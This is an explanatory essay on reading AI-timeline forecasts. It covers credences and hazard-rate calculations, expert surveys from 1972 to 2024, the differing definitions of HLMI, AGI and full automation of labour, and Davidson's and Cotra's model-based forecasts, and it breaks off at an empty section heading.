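# Giving and Reading Probabilities for Transformative AI by 2030 and 2080

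## What does a probability of transformative AI by 2030 or 2080 state?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Nobody knows when such AI will exist, or whether it ever will, so people who study the question give probabilities that it will arrive by certain dates, such as a 10% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2080. Researchers have gathered such forecasts, or rough early versions of them, since 1972 from computer scientists, professional forecasters and the general public. The event has several names, and the most general is human-level AI, which means machines that match or beat people across most or all work. Many questioners also tell respondents to assume that no catastrophe stops science in the meantime.

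### A degree of belief about something that happens once

Each of these numbers is a credence, a person's degree of belief in a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. Philosophers often explain the scale through betting. In the simple version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, a person with a credence of 0.1 in a claim can acceptably pay up to $10 for a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true. So a forecaster who gives a 10% probability to transformative AI by the end of 2030 should regard $10 as a fair price for such a ticket. Betting is more useful for explaining what a credence means than for measuring one. Someone who hates the anxiety of gambling may refuse a cheap ticket on a claim she firmly believes, and with transformative AI, nobody can say what $100 would buy after an upheaval on the scale of the industrial revolution.

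A measured frequency is a different kind of quantity. A die shows a two in about one roll out of six, which anyone can check by rolling it many times. SIUE's *A quick intro to the main interpretations of probability*, a set of university teaching notes, describes the probability of an event as how often it occurs within some reference class, such as all rolls of the die. Transformative AI comes once or not at all, and Wikipedia's *Probability interpretations* lists single cases as covered by the degree-of-belief view but not the frequency view. A forecaster can assemble a reference class, for instance from earlier world-changing technologies, but choosing the class is already a judgement.

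Arbital's *Interpretations of "probability"* gives the example of a coin that someone has flipped and covered. The coin has already landed, so "50% heads" describes the onlooker's ignorance rather than a property of the coin. Similarly, a 10% probability of transformative AI by 2030 describes what a forecaster knows and how she weighs it. Two well-informed people can give 5% and 40% without either having misread a measurement, because no instrument measures this probability. Neither an arrival in 2029 nor the lack of one by 2030 would show by itself that 10% was the wrong forecast.

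Credences still have to be consistent with one another. In the encyclopedia's example, a person with a credence of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its denial would, at those prices, pay $105 for two tickets, one on the claim and one on its denial, that together pay exactly $100. Anything that has happened by 2030 has also happened by 2080, so nobody can coherently give 2080 a lower probability than 2030.

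Coherence does not settle which probability a forecaster should give, however. Someone who knows nothing can't settle it by spreading belief evenly over the possibilities either, because the result depends on how the possibilities are measured. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* illustrates this with a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. An even spread over side length gives a cube a 1/2 chance of having a side under six inches, but an even spread over face area gives 1/4, and one over volume gives 1/8. Similarly, if a forecaster claims to know nothing about AI, an even spread over calendar years and an even spread over amounts of computing power will generally give different chances for 2030.

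The figures are also less precise than they may look. In *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, Muehlhauser (2015) gave a 70% probability that human-level AI would arrive in 10 to 120 years, or between 2025 and 2135. He added that if he forgot his answer and was asked again, he might well say 15 to 90 years.

### The curve behind two numbers

Behind any pair of dated probabilities lies a whole curve. The cumulative distribution gives, for each year, the probability that the event has happened by then. It can only rise or stay level. The year in which it reaches 50% is the median year. A third quantity, the hazard, is the chance that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. Writing F(t) for the cumulative probability at the end of year t, the hazard in that year is

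h(t) = [F(t) − F(t−1)] / [1 − F(t−1)].

If the hazard stays at h for n years, the probability that the event has not happened is multiplied by (1 − h) each year, and so by (1 − h)^n over the n years.

If a forecaster says at the end of 2026 that transformative AI has a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 and a 60% chance by the end of 2080, she is assigning 10% to the years 2027 to 2030, 50% to 2031 to 2080, and 40% to later or never. To get yearly figures, we have to assume how the probability is spread within each period, and the simplest assumption is a constant hazard within each one.

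- Up to 2030, four years take the chance of "not yet" from 100% to 90%. So (1 − h)^4 = 0.90, and h is about 2.6% a year.
- From 2031 to 2080, fifty years take it from 90% to 40%. So (1 − h)^50 = 0.40/0.90, and h is about 1.6% a year.
- At that later rate "not yet" falls from 90% to 50% in a little over 36 years, which puts the median year at about 2067.

The median is the least reliable of these results because it depends entirely on assuming a steady hazard. If the same forecaster spreads the 50% between the two dates evenly over 2031 to 2040, her median is the end of 2038. If she spreads it evenly over 2071 to 2080, her median is the end of 2078. Her answers for 2030 and 2080 are still 10% and 60% in each case.

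The two numbers do determine what she should think in 2031 if transformative AI has not arrived and she has learned nothing else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the standard rule for updating credences, which is to set the probability of whatever the evidence has ruled out to zero and scale up the rest in proportion. Her 10% for 2027 to 2030 drops to zero, and her 50% for the following fifty years becomes 50/90, or about 56%. Four years without transformative AI would therefore lower her probability for 2080 only slightly, from 60% to about 56%.

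News reports often give only a median year, so the calculation is also useful in reverse, starting from the median. The forecasters in this table all have a median of 2067 and a constant hazard within each period, but they give different probabilities for transformative AI by 2030.

| Probability by end of 2030 | Yearly hazard to 2030 | Yearly hazard afterwards | Probability by end of 2080 |
|---|---|---|---|
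| 1% | 0.25% | 1.9% | 61% |
| 10% | 2.6% | 1.6% | 60% |
| 30% | 8.5% | 0.9% | 56% |

Their answers differ by five percentage points for 2080 but by a factor of thirty for 2030, so the median gives almost no information about 2030.

### The share that goes to "never"

Our forecaster must also decide how to divide the 40% left over after 2080 between later arrival and no arrival. If the hazard stayed at 1.6% a year, her curve would reach 71% by 2100 and 94% by 2200, and would approach 100% after that. A constant hazard therefore gives no weight to the possibility that transformative AI never comes. If someone gives 20% to "never", their curve levels off at 80% and their hazard must eventually fall towards zero. Anyone who gives "never" more than 50% has no median year.

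How many people answer "never" depends a good deal on how the question offers that option. In 2006, participants at a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop that founded the field were asked for the earliest date by which machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of 123 answers, 50 were "never". Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, report a poll from 2012 and 2013 in which respondents instead named the years by which the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, with a "never" box beside each. Of 170 respondents, two ticked the box at 10%, seven at 50% and 28 at 90%. Ticking it at 90% means only that the respondent thinks the probability will never reach 90%, so those 28 need not have thought the event unlikely.

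Müller and Bostrom left "never" ticks out of their averages, so their median year for 90%, 2075, describes only respondents whose probability reaches 90%. Counting the others as later than any date could make the median later but not earlier. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, had no "never" box in their 2018 survey. They treated any answer of more than 5,000 years as "never", and 15 of the 164 respondents gave at least one such answer. They also excluded those answers from the numerical analysis.

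### Before 2030 begins, or before it ends?

"By 2030" can mean before the year begins or before it ends. For someone speaking at the end of 2026, the first reading leaves three years and the second leaves four. At a hazard of 2.6% a year, the same belief gives a probability of 7.6% on the shorter reading and 10% on the longer. For the forecaster in the table who says 30%, the shorter reading gives about 23%. Ten years earlier, the windows would have been thirteen and fourteen years, and few people would have noticed the difference. For 2080, the choice of reading still makes no practical difference (59% against 60%).

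The date on which a forecaster gives a probability also matters. Ten per cent by the end of 2030 works out at about 1% a year if she gave it at the end of 2020, and 2.6% a year if she gives it at the end of 2026. If she has repeated "10% by 2030" throughout, she has more than doubled her yearly hazard.

### Why questioners ask for a near date and a far one

The probability for a near date helps people decide what to do now. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argues in *Forecasting transformative AI* that the sooner such AI might come, the more it matters to think today about how to make the change go well. A 10% chance within four years may justify preparations that would be premature if the same 10% chance were forty years away, and for this purpose it hardly matters whether the forecaster's median is 2050 or 2090. The probability for the far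 date shows whether she expects the event this century. Readers can't infer that from a low probability for 2030, because she might expect the event later or never. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, which reports a survey of the American public, covers both near and far dates by asking for probabilities within 10, 20 and 50 years.

A probability for an intermediate date can change a reader's estimate of the median by more than a decade. In 2021, Karnofsky forecast when AI could automate essentially all the work of advancing science and technology. He gave a chance of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two in three by 2100. Taking the 2036 figure as exactly 10% gives a hazard of roughly 0.7% a year until 2036, which rises to 2.4% a year between 2036 and 2060 and falls to 1% a year after that. A reader who had only his numbers for 2036 and 2100, and assumed a constant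 hazard between them, would put his median at about 2074, some fourteen years later than the one he stated.

### From a show of hands to repeated surveys

The earliest known poll on the subject asked for a number of years rather than a probability. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, an article in *Nature*, wrote that there was no objective basis for predicting machine intelligence and that one could only record samples of opinion. His graph shows how long sixty-seven British and American computer scientists, polled in 1972, thought it would take before a computing system exhibited intelligence at adult human level. Müller and Bostrom read these values off the graph: 0 for five years, 1 for ten, 17 for twenty, 19 for fifty and 25 for more than fifty. They label the values percentages, but the total is 62, and Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, counts sixty-three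 respondents, so the values are probably numbers of respondents. On that reading, the median answer was fifty years, or 2022. Grace remarks that this wait was no shorter than in most later surveys, and that with so few options some people may have rounded thirty-five years up to fifty.

AI Impacts, a research group that collects AI forecasts, could not establish in its summary, *Michie Survey*, whether Michie ran the poll himself. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say Michie polled the audience of a lecture series at University College London. Michie says only that his article grew out of lectures there, and describes the respondents as people working in or close to machine intelligence.

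The larger limitation is that each respondent named only a stretch of years, so the graph shows how opinion varied among people, not how likely any one of them thought each date was. Eighteen of the 62 respondents (29%) expected human-level machines within twenty years, but that share is not a probability. All 62 could have given a 20% probability to such machines arriving by 1992, including those who answered fifty years.

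By 2011, pollsters were asking each respondent for several points on their own probability curve. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) asked 35 people at a conference for the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, and the median answers were 2028, 2050 and 2150. The poll of 2012 and 2013 put nearly the same question to 549 people in four groups, including the hundred most cited authors in AI. It received 170 replies, with median answers of 2022, 2040 and 2075. Both samples were small, and the 2011 respondents had chosen to attend a conference on machine intelligence, so the difference between the two sets of medians is weak evidence of any shift in expert opinion.

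Muehlhauser wanted someone to run much the same survey every three or five years. From a rough look at the forecasts collected up to 2015, he thought the median had moved later by about a year for every year that passed, a pattern that can't be seen in a single poll. AI Impacts later ran its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, now repeatedly surveys a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). With a standing panel, a change in the answers is more likely to come from people changing their minds than from a change in who responds.

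## Which event is being forecast?

Successive surveys can show a trend only if they concern the same event, and forecasters have used the term HLMI (high-level machine intelligence) for several different events. Müller and Bostrom used it for a machine that matches or beats a typical human in most professions. In ESPAI, it means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, it means AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task, which excludes physical work. One person could, without contradiction, give these three events median years a decade or more apart.

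### What each definition requires

The least demanding event in common use is probably the "weakly general" AI of Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast events. It requires a single system that can pass a text-only Turing test, solve puzzles about ambiguous pronouns, reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics part of a US college admissions exam, and learn an old Atari game from less than 100 hours of play. All of these tasks are done on a screen, and none amounts to a job. Metaculus has a separate question about the "first general AI system", which must pass a longer Turing test with more hostile questioning, exams in dozens of academic subjects, programming problems, and a robotics test in which it assembles a model car from written instructions. For both questions, a developer must have built and announced the system, but nobody has to buy or use it.

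Müller and Bostrom define HLMI by performance at work rather than on tests, but their wording is looser than it looks. Because the machine only has to manage "most" professions, it could fail at nearly half of them, perhaps including every manual trade, and still qualify. It also only has to match a "typical human", who would be a very poor surgeon, so read literally, the standard for surgery is easy to meet. Respondents presumably pictured a typical surgeon instead, but the definition doesn't specify this.

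LEAP's panel has a much stricter standard. Its definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), used in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which covers a survey from spring 2026, requires AI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, within a cost limit. ESPAI's HLMI covers more work, because "every task" includes physical work such as wiring a house and folding laundry. However, ESPAI doesn't specify which human workers the machines have to beat, so a respondent's standard for office work may be lower than LEAP's if they imagine average workers, or higher if they imagine the best. Full automation of labour (FAOL), ESPAI's other event, applies the same comparison to whole occupations. Both ESPAI definitions exclude anything for which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving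 on a jury.

Requiring machines to be cheaper than workers can change a forecast by years. A machine that performs surgery better than any surgeon, but at ten times the cost, could count towards Müller and Bostrom's HLMI but not towards ESPAI's. The essay *What will remain for people to do* defines AGI as machines that perform all economically useful tasks more productively than people. A more productive machine can still be more expensive than a worker if it costs enough to build and run.

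This table lists the definitions other than transformative AI very roughly from least to most demanding. Transformative AI doesn't fit this order because it is defined by its effects on the world rather than by what machines can do. If machines could do every job but governments kept them out of use, ESPAI's conditions would be met but little would change. A system that only sped up scientific research might transform the world even if it couldn't wire a house.

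| Event | What machines must do | Feasibility or adoption? | Physical work? | Price condition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general" AI | Pass a fixed set of tests | A working system; no adoption | No | No |
| Metaculus, "first general" AI | Pass a harder set of tests | A working system; no adoption | Yes, one assembly task | No |
| Müller and Bostrom's HLMI | Most professions, as well as a typical human | Feasibility | Some, but "most" leaves room to fail at it | No |
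| LEAP's AGI | Every mainly non-physical occupation, better than the 90th-percentile professional | Feasibility | No | Yes, a cost limit |
| ESPAI's HLMI | Every task, better than human workers | Feasibility | Yes | Yes, cheaper than human workers |
| ESPAI's FAOL | Every occupation, better than human workers | Feasibility | Yes | Yes, cheaper than human workers |
| Transformative AI | Change the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did | Adoption, in practice | Not specified | No |

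The order is only approximate. A system that could do the work of most professions but couldn't assemble the model car would meet Müller and Bostrom's condition but fail Metaculus's harder condition.

### How ESPAI works

ESPAI is the main source of long-run figures for both of its events. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey, the organisers write individually to every researcher they can contact who has published at certain leading AI venues. They used two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2022 and expanded to six venues in 2023, when they wrote to around 20,000 people. AI Impacts puts the 2,778 who took part at 15% of those it contacted. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", to avoid attracting people with strong views about AI risk, and respondents were paid. Before launch, the organisers asked test respondents to explain aloud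 what they thought each question meant.

Most questions go to a random 5 to 50% of respondents, which lets the organisers ask more questions without making the survey longer. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), the journal paper on the 2022 and 2023 rounds, reports 2023 forecasts from 1,714 people for HLMI and 774 for FAOL. These numbers are smaller because each question went to only some respondents. On average, 96% of those who saw a normal question answered it. The wording is also randomised, so half the respondents give probabilities for fixed years throughout, and half give years for fixed probabilities.

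The organisers ran the fourth round in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, reports that the organisers emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%. They removed people invited by mistake and analysed the remaining 1,580 replies. They also warned that the sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which have been publishing less at these venues. The forecasts therefore reflect what mostly academic authors thought about 21 months before publication.

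### Two dates for nearly the same event

The table below gives the years in which the average of the respondents' probability curves reaches 50%. The figures for the 2016 to 2023 surveys come from Grace and colleagues, and those for 2024 come from Portfolio. The last column divides the number of years from the survey to FAOL by the number from the survey to HLMI.

| Survey | Respondents | HLMI, 50% | FAOL, 50% | Gap | Ratio of waits |
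|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years | 4.1 |

This is strange, because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every job, or nearly every job. If anything, FAOL is slightly easier on a literal reading, since its definition requires only that such machines "could be built". FAOL should therefore come at about the same time as HLMI or before it, but in all four surveys researchers put it more than half a century later.

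Comparing probabilities for the same year shows the size of the inconsistency. In the 2023 forecasts, HLMI had a 10% probability by 2027 and 50% by 2047, while FAOL had 10% by 2037 and 50% by 2116. If we assume a constant hazard between these points, HLMI has a probability of about 33% by 2037, compared with 10% for FAOL, and 50% by 2047, compared with about 16%. Someone who held both forecasts would have to give at least a 34% probability to a very odd situation in 2047, in which machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people but can't do every job.

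AI Impacts says respondents randomly received one of the available questions at each stage, so the two dates probably come largely from different people. Because the assignment was random, we can't explain the gap by supposing that optimists were asked about tasks and pessimists about jobs. The mix of wordings doesn't explain it either, because the question about each event had both a year-first and a probability-first version.

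The gap has shrunk in years since 2022, and it fell below sixty for the first time in the 2024 round. But it has grown in proportion, since researchers expected to wait 2.7 times as long for FAOL as for HLMI in 2016 and 4.1 times as long in 2024. The FAOL date has also moved far more than the HLMI date, going 28 years later between 2016 and 2022 and then 48 years earlier in a single year, perhaps partly because people have only a rough sense of such distant dates. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports median answers from 2016 of 50, 100 and 200 years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of FAOL, which look more like ways of saying "a very long time" than like estimates.

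### Why might researchers put jobs so much later than tasks?

Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what explains the gap, and Portfolio reports that the explanation was still unclear to the organisers after the 2024 round. There are four main possible explanations.

People may understand "task" and "occupation" differently. Elsewhere in the survey, a task is something short and well specified, such as transcribing speech, folding laundry or assembling LEGO from instructions. In 2023 respondents expected all but six of 39 such tasks to have at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years. A reader who has such tasks in mind could find "every task" fairly near. "Surgeon" brings to mind a wider range of work, including handling emergencies, working with colleagues and taking responsibility. Economists also have reason to treat a job as more than a fixed list of tasks. *Beyond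 Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) compares accounting clerks with inventory clerks and finds that computers' takeover of routine tasks had opposite effects on employment and wages in the two occupations. When automation removes a job's simpler tasks, the remaining work is harder and requires more expertise. Someone who sees jobs this way would expect a difficult core to remain long after machines had taken over most of the work.

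This helps to explain why the answers differ, but it doesn't make them consistent, because the difficult core also consists of tasks and HLMI requires machines to do every one. Another result from the 2023 survey suggests that thinking about jobs lengthens the forecast. The organisers asked respondents how much of the way to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it. Extrapolating from the answers, and ignoring any acceleration, gives a median of 19 more years, which is much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. The comparison is loose, because human-level performance in a single area of AI is a much smaller achievement than either event.

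Another possible explanation is the order of the questions. Before giving a date for full automation of labour (FAOL), respondents gave dates for four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher). They then had to name an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last to become fully automatable, and date that too. This would make it hard to give an early date for FAOL, because labour is fully automatable only when the last occupation is, and they had just dated one they expected to be among the last.

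The effect on a careful respondent could be large. Suppose she gives each of three difficult jobs a 70% chance of being automatable by 2050. If the three were independent, the chance that all of them are automatable by then would be 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. Real jobs aren't independent, since one advance may make many of them automatable at once, but the probability for all jobs can't be higher than the probability for the hardest one. The same reasoning applies to "every task", but respondents who answered about HLMI hadn't just spent several questions looking for the hardest task. The organisers could test this explanation by having a random half of the HLMI group first name the last task they expect machines to master. If that moved the HLMI date by decades, it would explain much of the puzzle.

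People may also have answered the FAOL question as though it were about adoption. Both definitions include the words "Think feasibility, not adoption", but "full automation of labour" sounds like a state of the economy in which people no longer work, whereas "high-level machine intelligence" sounds like a property of machines. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of AGI forecasts for decision-makers, makes this mistake when it describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. If people who study these surveys professionally can misread the definition, a researcher answering the questions in a quarter of an hour presumably can too.

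The size of the gap suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. *My AI Opinions*, a blog post by Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, estimates that personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable in most jobs to being used in most jobs. A delay of that length could account for the ten years between HLMI and FAOL at the 10% level in 2023, but not for the 69 years at the 50% level, unless respondents were imagining the last employer replacing the last worker, as some may have been. *What will remain for people to do* examines what paid work would be left even after machines had become more productive than people at everything. Anyone who expects quite a lot to be left could put the literal end of human labour centuries away.

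The remaining possible explanation is that only the HLMI question included the continuity clause, an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Omitting the clause from the FAOL question should make FAOL forecasts later, but this could explain the whole gap only if respondents thought such a disruption more likely than not before 2047.

Of the four explanations, the series of questions about single jobs seems to me the most convincing as a main cause, because every FAOL respondent answered them and it doesn't assume that anyone misread anything. But the two questions differed in several ways at once, so these surveys can't show how much each difference contributed. For now, both dates are the same population's answers to almost the same question. Someone who cites 2047, or now 2042, as the year researchers expect human-level AI is citing the earlier of two answers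 and should give the later one too.

### When some people think it has already happened

Being vague about the definition did little harm when every definition described something far beyond existing systems, because few decisions depend on whether an event has a 3% or a 5% chance of happening in the next few years. As systems improve, they meet the easier definitions first. The probability of those events rises to 100%, while the probability that machines can do every physical job more cheaply than people may still be a few per cent. The choice of definition can then affect the forecast more than anything the forecaster believes about AI.

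When OpenAI released its Astra model in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, hinted that the model might mark the beginning of the AGI era, according to a Bloomberg article carried by Insider.gr. The news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers online between 1 and 9 October. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% of them (23 people) thought that AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. But in the spring, the median expert on the LEAP panel put AGI at 2050, assuming it arrives this century.

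Much of that difference probably comes from the definitions. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. A "wide range" of tasks is far less than every non-physical occupation, and a well-trained person is easier to match than the 90th-percentile professional. The respondents also differ, and we can't tell from a poll of 103 people how much of the gap comes from each cause.

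A shared definition does not remove the disagreement either. Cybernews gave a definition of AGI, and under it about a fifth of respondents thought AGI was already here, while 52.4% thought it still required a fundamental breakthrough. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* treats the belief that AGI already exists as a sign of continuing dispute over what the term means. Either many respondents used their own definition despite the one given, or its phrase "a wide range" was loose enough to allow both answers.

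More precise wording could settle that sort of dispute, but some disagreements would remain. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, a review of an earlier forecasting exercise by the research group Epoch AI, found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 and people who expected it later were about equally good at predicting scores on benchmarks, the standard tests for AI systems. Epoch AI points out that someone can expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still expect a long wait for HLMI if they think benchmarks are a poor guide to how close it is. It gives the example of Eli Lifland, whose median year for AGI was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued publicly that AGI is several decades away. They disagree about what the test results mean for real work, which no definition of AGI will resolve.

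Listing tasks that AI can't do has also become less useful. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), in which an academic AI researcher describes a safety event held that October, reports that it is now very hard to find a concrete task that researchers confidently say AI won't manage soon. Some of them expect AI to surpass people at every cognitive task before long. A definition that depends on one or two supposedly hard tasks may therefore be met well before anyone notices much change in the workplace.

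Forecasting capability and adoption separately avoids some of this confusion. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He then forecasts how long after that AI will actually do at least half of those jobs, giving a 25% chance of under three years and a 50% chance of under ten. Medians don't strictly add up, but his two together suggest adoption on that scale around the mid-2040s, about a decade later than a reader would expect from the 2034 figure alone.

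## How does a forecaster arrive at a distribution?

Some forecasters weigh what they know and state the probabilities that seem right to them, while others calculate theirs with a model. Convergence Analysis' *Timelines to Transformative AI* classifies published forecasts as judgement-based or model-based. Model-based forecasts also depend on judgement, because somebody has to choose the inputs, and one choice can move the result by decades. But a model lets readers see the inputs and try others.

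### Counting the years without success

The simplest kind of model leaves out everything about how AI works. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began. Since then this person has learned only how much effort has gone into the field and that it hasn't produced AGI, which Davidson defines as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Davidson then estimates how likely this person should think AGI is by a given year.

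One classic method is Laplace's rule of succession, which treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success and starts by assuming that every value of that chance is equally likely. After n years without success, the probability of success in the next year is 1/(n + 2). Counting 64 years without AGI by 2020, Davidson gets a 20% probability of AGI by 2036. But the same rule would have given a 50% probability of AGI in the first year of research and 91% within ten years. Those probabilities are implausibly high given how long ambitious research usually takes.

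Davidson therefore replaces Laplace's 50% with a much lower probability for the first year, 1/X. On his preferred setting for how quickly failures should lower the estimate, the probability of success after n failed years is 1/(X + n) in the next year, 1/(X + n + 1) in the year after if that one fails too, and so on. Multiplying the chances of failure makes most of the terms cancel, which leaves

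P(no success in m more years) = (X + n − 1) / (X + n + m − 1).

The choice of X matters most, and Davidson bases it on reference classes. In the full Open Philanthropy report, he lists eleven cases in which a scientific field achieved an ambitious aim, with a median time of 75 years. The list leaves out fields that failed, so he uses a more conservative 25% chance of success within a century, which corresponds to a first-year probability of 1/300. Notable mathematical conjectures get solved at a rate of about 1 in 170 a year. Because technologies that transform work and society are so rare, he puts the first-year probability below 1/130 on that comparison. He settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 in the middle, and calls all the arguments fairly weak.

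The years from 1956 to 2026 count as 71 failures. With X = 300, the chance of no AGI in the next four years is 370/374, so the probability of AGI by the end of 2030 is about 1%. The chance of no AGI by the end of 2080 is 370/424, so the probability of AGI by then is about 13%.

| First-year probability | AGI by end of 2030 | AGI by end of 2080 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 0.4% | 5% |
| 1/300 | 1.1% | 13% |
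| 1/100 | 2.3% | 24% |
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 5.3% | 43% |

With X = 300, seventy-one years of failure have lowered the yearly chance of success only from 1/300 to 1/371. The low probability in this model therefore comes mostly from the initial estimate, and not from the long record of failure that people sometimes cite as evidence that AGI must be far off. Someone who starts at 1/300 already thinks success within 71 years is unlikely, so failure over that period is little surprise to them.

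Calendar years are a poor measure of effort, however, because AI research has grown unusually fast. Davidson's next version instead counts each 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI as a trial. He sets the chance per trial so that the probability is unchanged for a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research since 1930. He estimates that AI research has grown by about 11% a year. At that rate, each calendar year contains about 2.5 times as many trials as in a typical field, so the formula uses 176 past "years" instead of 71, and 10 future ones instead of 4. This doubles the probability for 2030 to about 2%. The probability for 2080 rises to 22%, but only if total researcher-years keep growing by 11% a year for another 54 years, to about 280 times the present total. The same adjustment raises Davidson's own figure for 2036 from 4% to 8%.

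He also tries counting each 1% increase in the computing used for the largest AI training run as a trial. Computing gets cheaper while developers spend more on it, so these trials accumulate even faster, and his central figure for 2036 rises to 15%.

In his final forecast, Davidson gives a starting weight of 30% to each of the three ways of counting and 10% to AGI being impossible. He gets an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100, though plausible inputs give anything from 1% to 18% for 2036. If AGI has not arrived by 2025, the 2036 figure drops to 4.6%. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, which compares several forecasts, lists 13% by 2060 for his method. Assuming a constant hazard between these dates, someone using his forecast at the end of 2026 would give roughly 2% by 2030 and 13% by 2080.

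Davidson also considers whether AGI might require several independent achievements rather than one. Surprisingly, requiring two raises the probability of AGI by 2036 slightly, from 4.2% to 5.4%, if he keeps the chance of success in the first century at about 25%. Less of that 25% then falls in the early decades, which have already passed. Ted Sanders and Ari Allyn-Feuer built a whole forecast by multiplying the probabilities of necessary steps.

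The method's main weakness is that it excludes evidence about how close AI is to the goal. In 2021 Davidson thought this made his near-term probabilities too high, since the systems of the time were nowhere near AGI. In 2026 the omission probably makes them too low, because someone in isolation wouldn't know that AI now speeds up the work of the engineers who build it. The method is also too coarse to distinguish between similar events. Davidson acknowledges that making AGI slightly easier or harder might not change his inputs, so the method can't help explain gaps like the one between HLMI and FAOL.

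### Estimating how much computing it would take

A forecaster can use evidence about AI itself by estimating what transformative AI would require and when developers will meet those requirements. The best-known attempt is Ajeya Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), usually called "biological anchors", which she wrote at Open Philanthropy. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Cotra said that by transformative AI she meant software that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the world economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25.

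Cotra estimated the computing needed to train such a system by comparing it with biological processes. Davidson's full Open Philanthropy report uses two of these comparisons. If a brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, thirty years of learning, or 10^9 seconds, takes about 10^24 operations. Evolution took about 10^41, counting the activity of every nervous system along the way. Cotra's other comparisons included neural networks of roughly brain size, which need more training the longer they must work before learning whether they did well. She weighted the comparisons to produce a probability distribution over the computing required.

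A forecaster converts a computing requirement into a date by projecting three trends: better algorithms reduce the requirement, computing gets cheaper, and developers spend more. Suppose transformative AI would have taken 10^30 operations with the methods of 2020. Cotra originally estimated that a dollar bought about 10^17 operations in 2020, so a billion dollars bought 10^26, which is too little by a factor of 10,000, or about 13.3 doublings. If the price of computing halves every 2.5 years and better algorithms halve the requirement equally fast, those doublings take about 17 years, and a billion-dollar budget is enough in 2037. A $100 billion budget would be enough in 2028.

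In this example, each factor of ten in the requirement adds about four years to the forecast. The two biological figures differ by seventeen factors of ten, or about seventy years if the trends held, which is why the resulting curve is so wide. The forecast therefore depends heavily on which comparison the forecaster chooses. GPT-3, a language system from 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train, a third of the figure for human learning, but it didn't transform the economy.

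According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Cotra's report gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra calculated when training such a system would become affordable, so the system could come somewhat later. Her best guess was an 18% chance by 2036, but *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* notes that her conservative inputs gave 2% and her aggressive ones 45%.

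Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, rejected the method and expected AI sooner. Cotra later acknowledged in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) that the size of a brain doesn't indicate what an AI system of equivalent size should be able to do. She compared the problem to guessing how well a mouse would write code if people had bred mice for coding over millennia. She also found that a dollar bought nearly ten times as much computing in 2020 as she had estimated. In the example above, correcting this would make every date about four years earlier.

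### Extrapolating what AI systems already do

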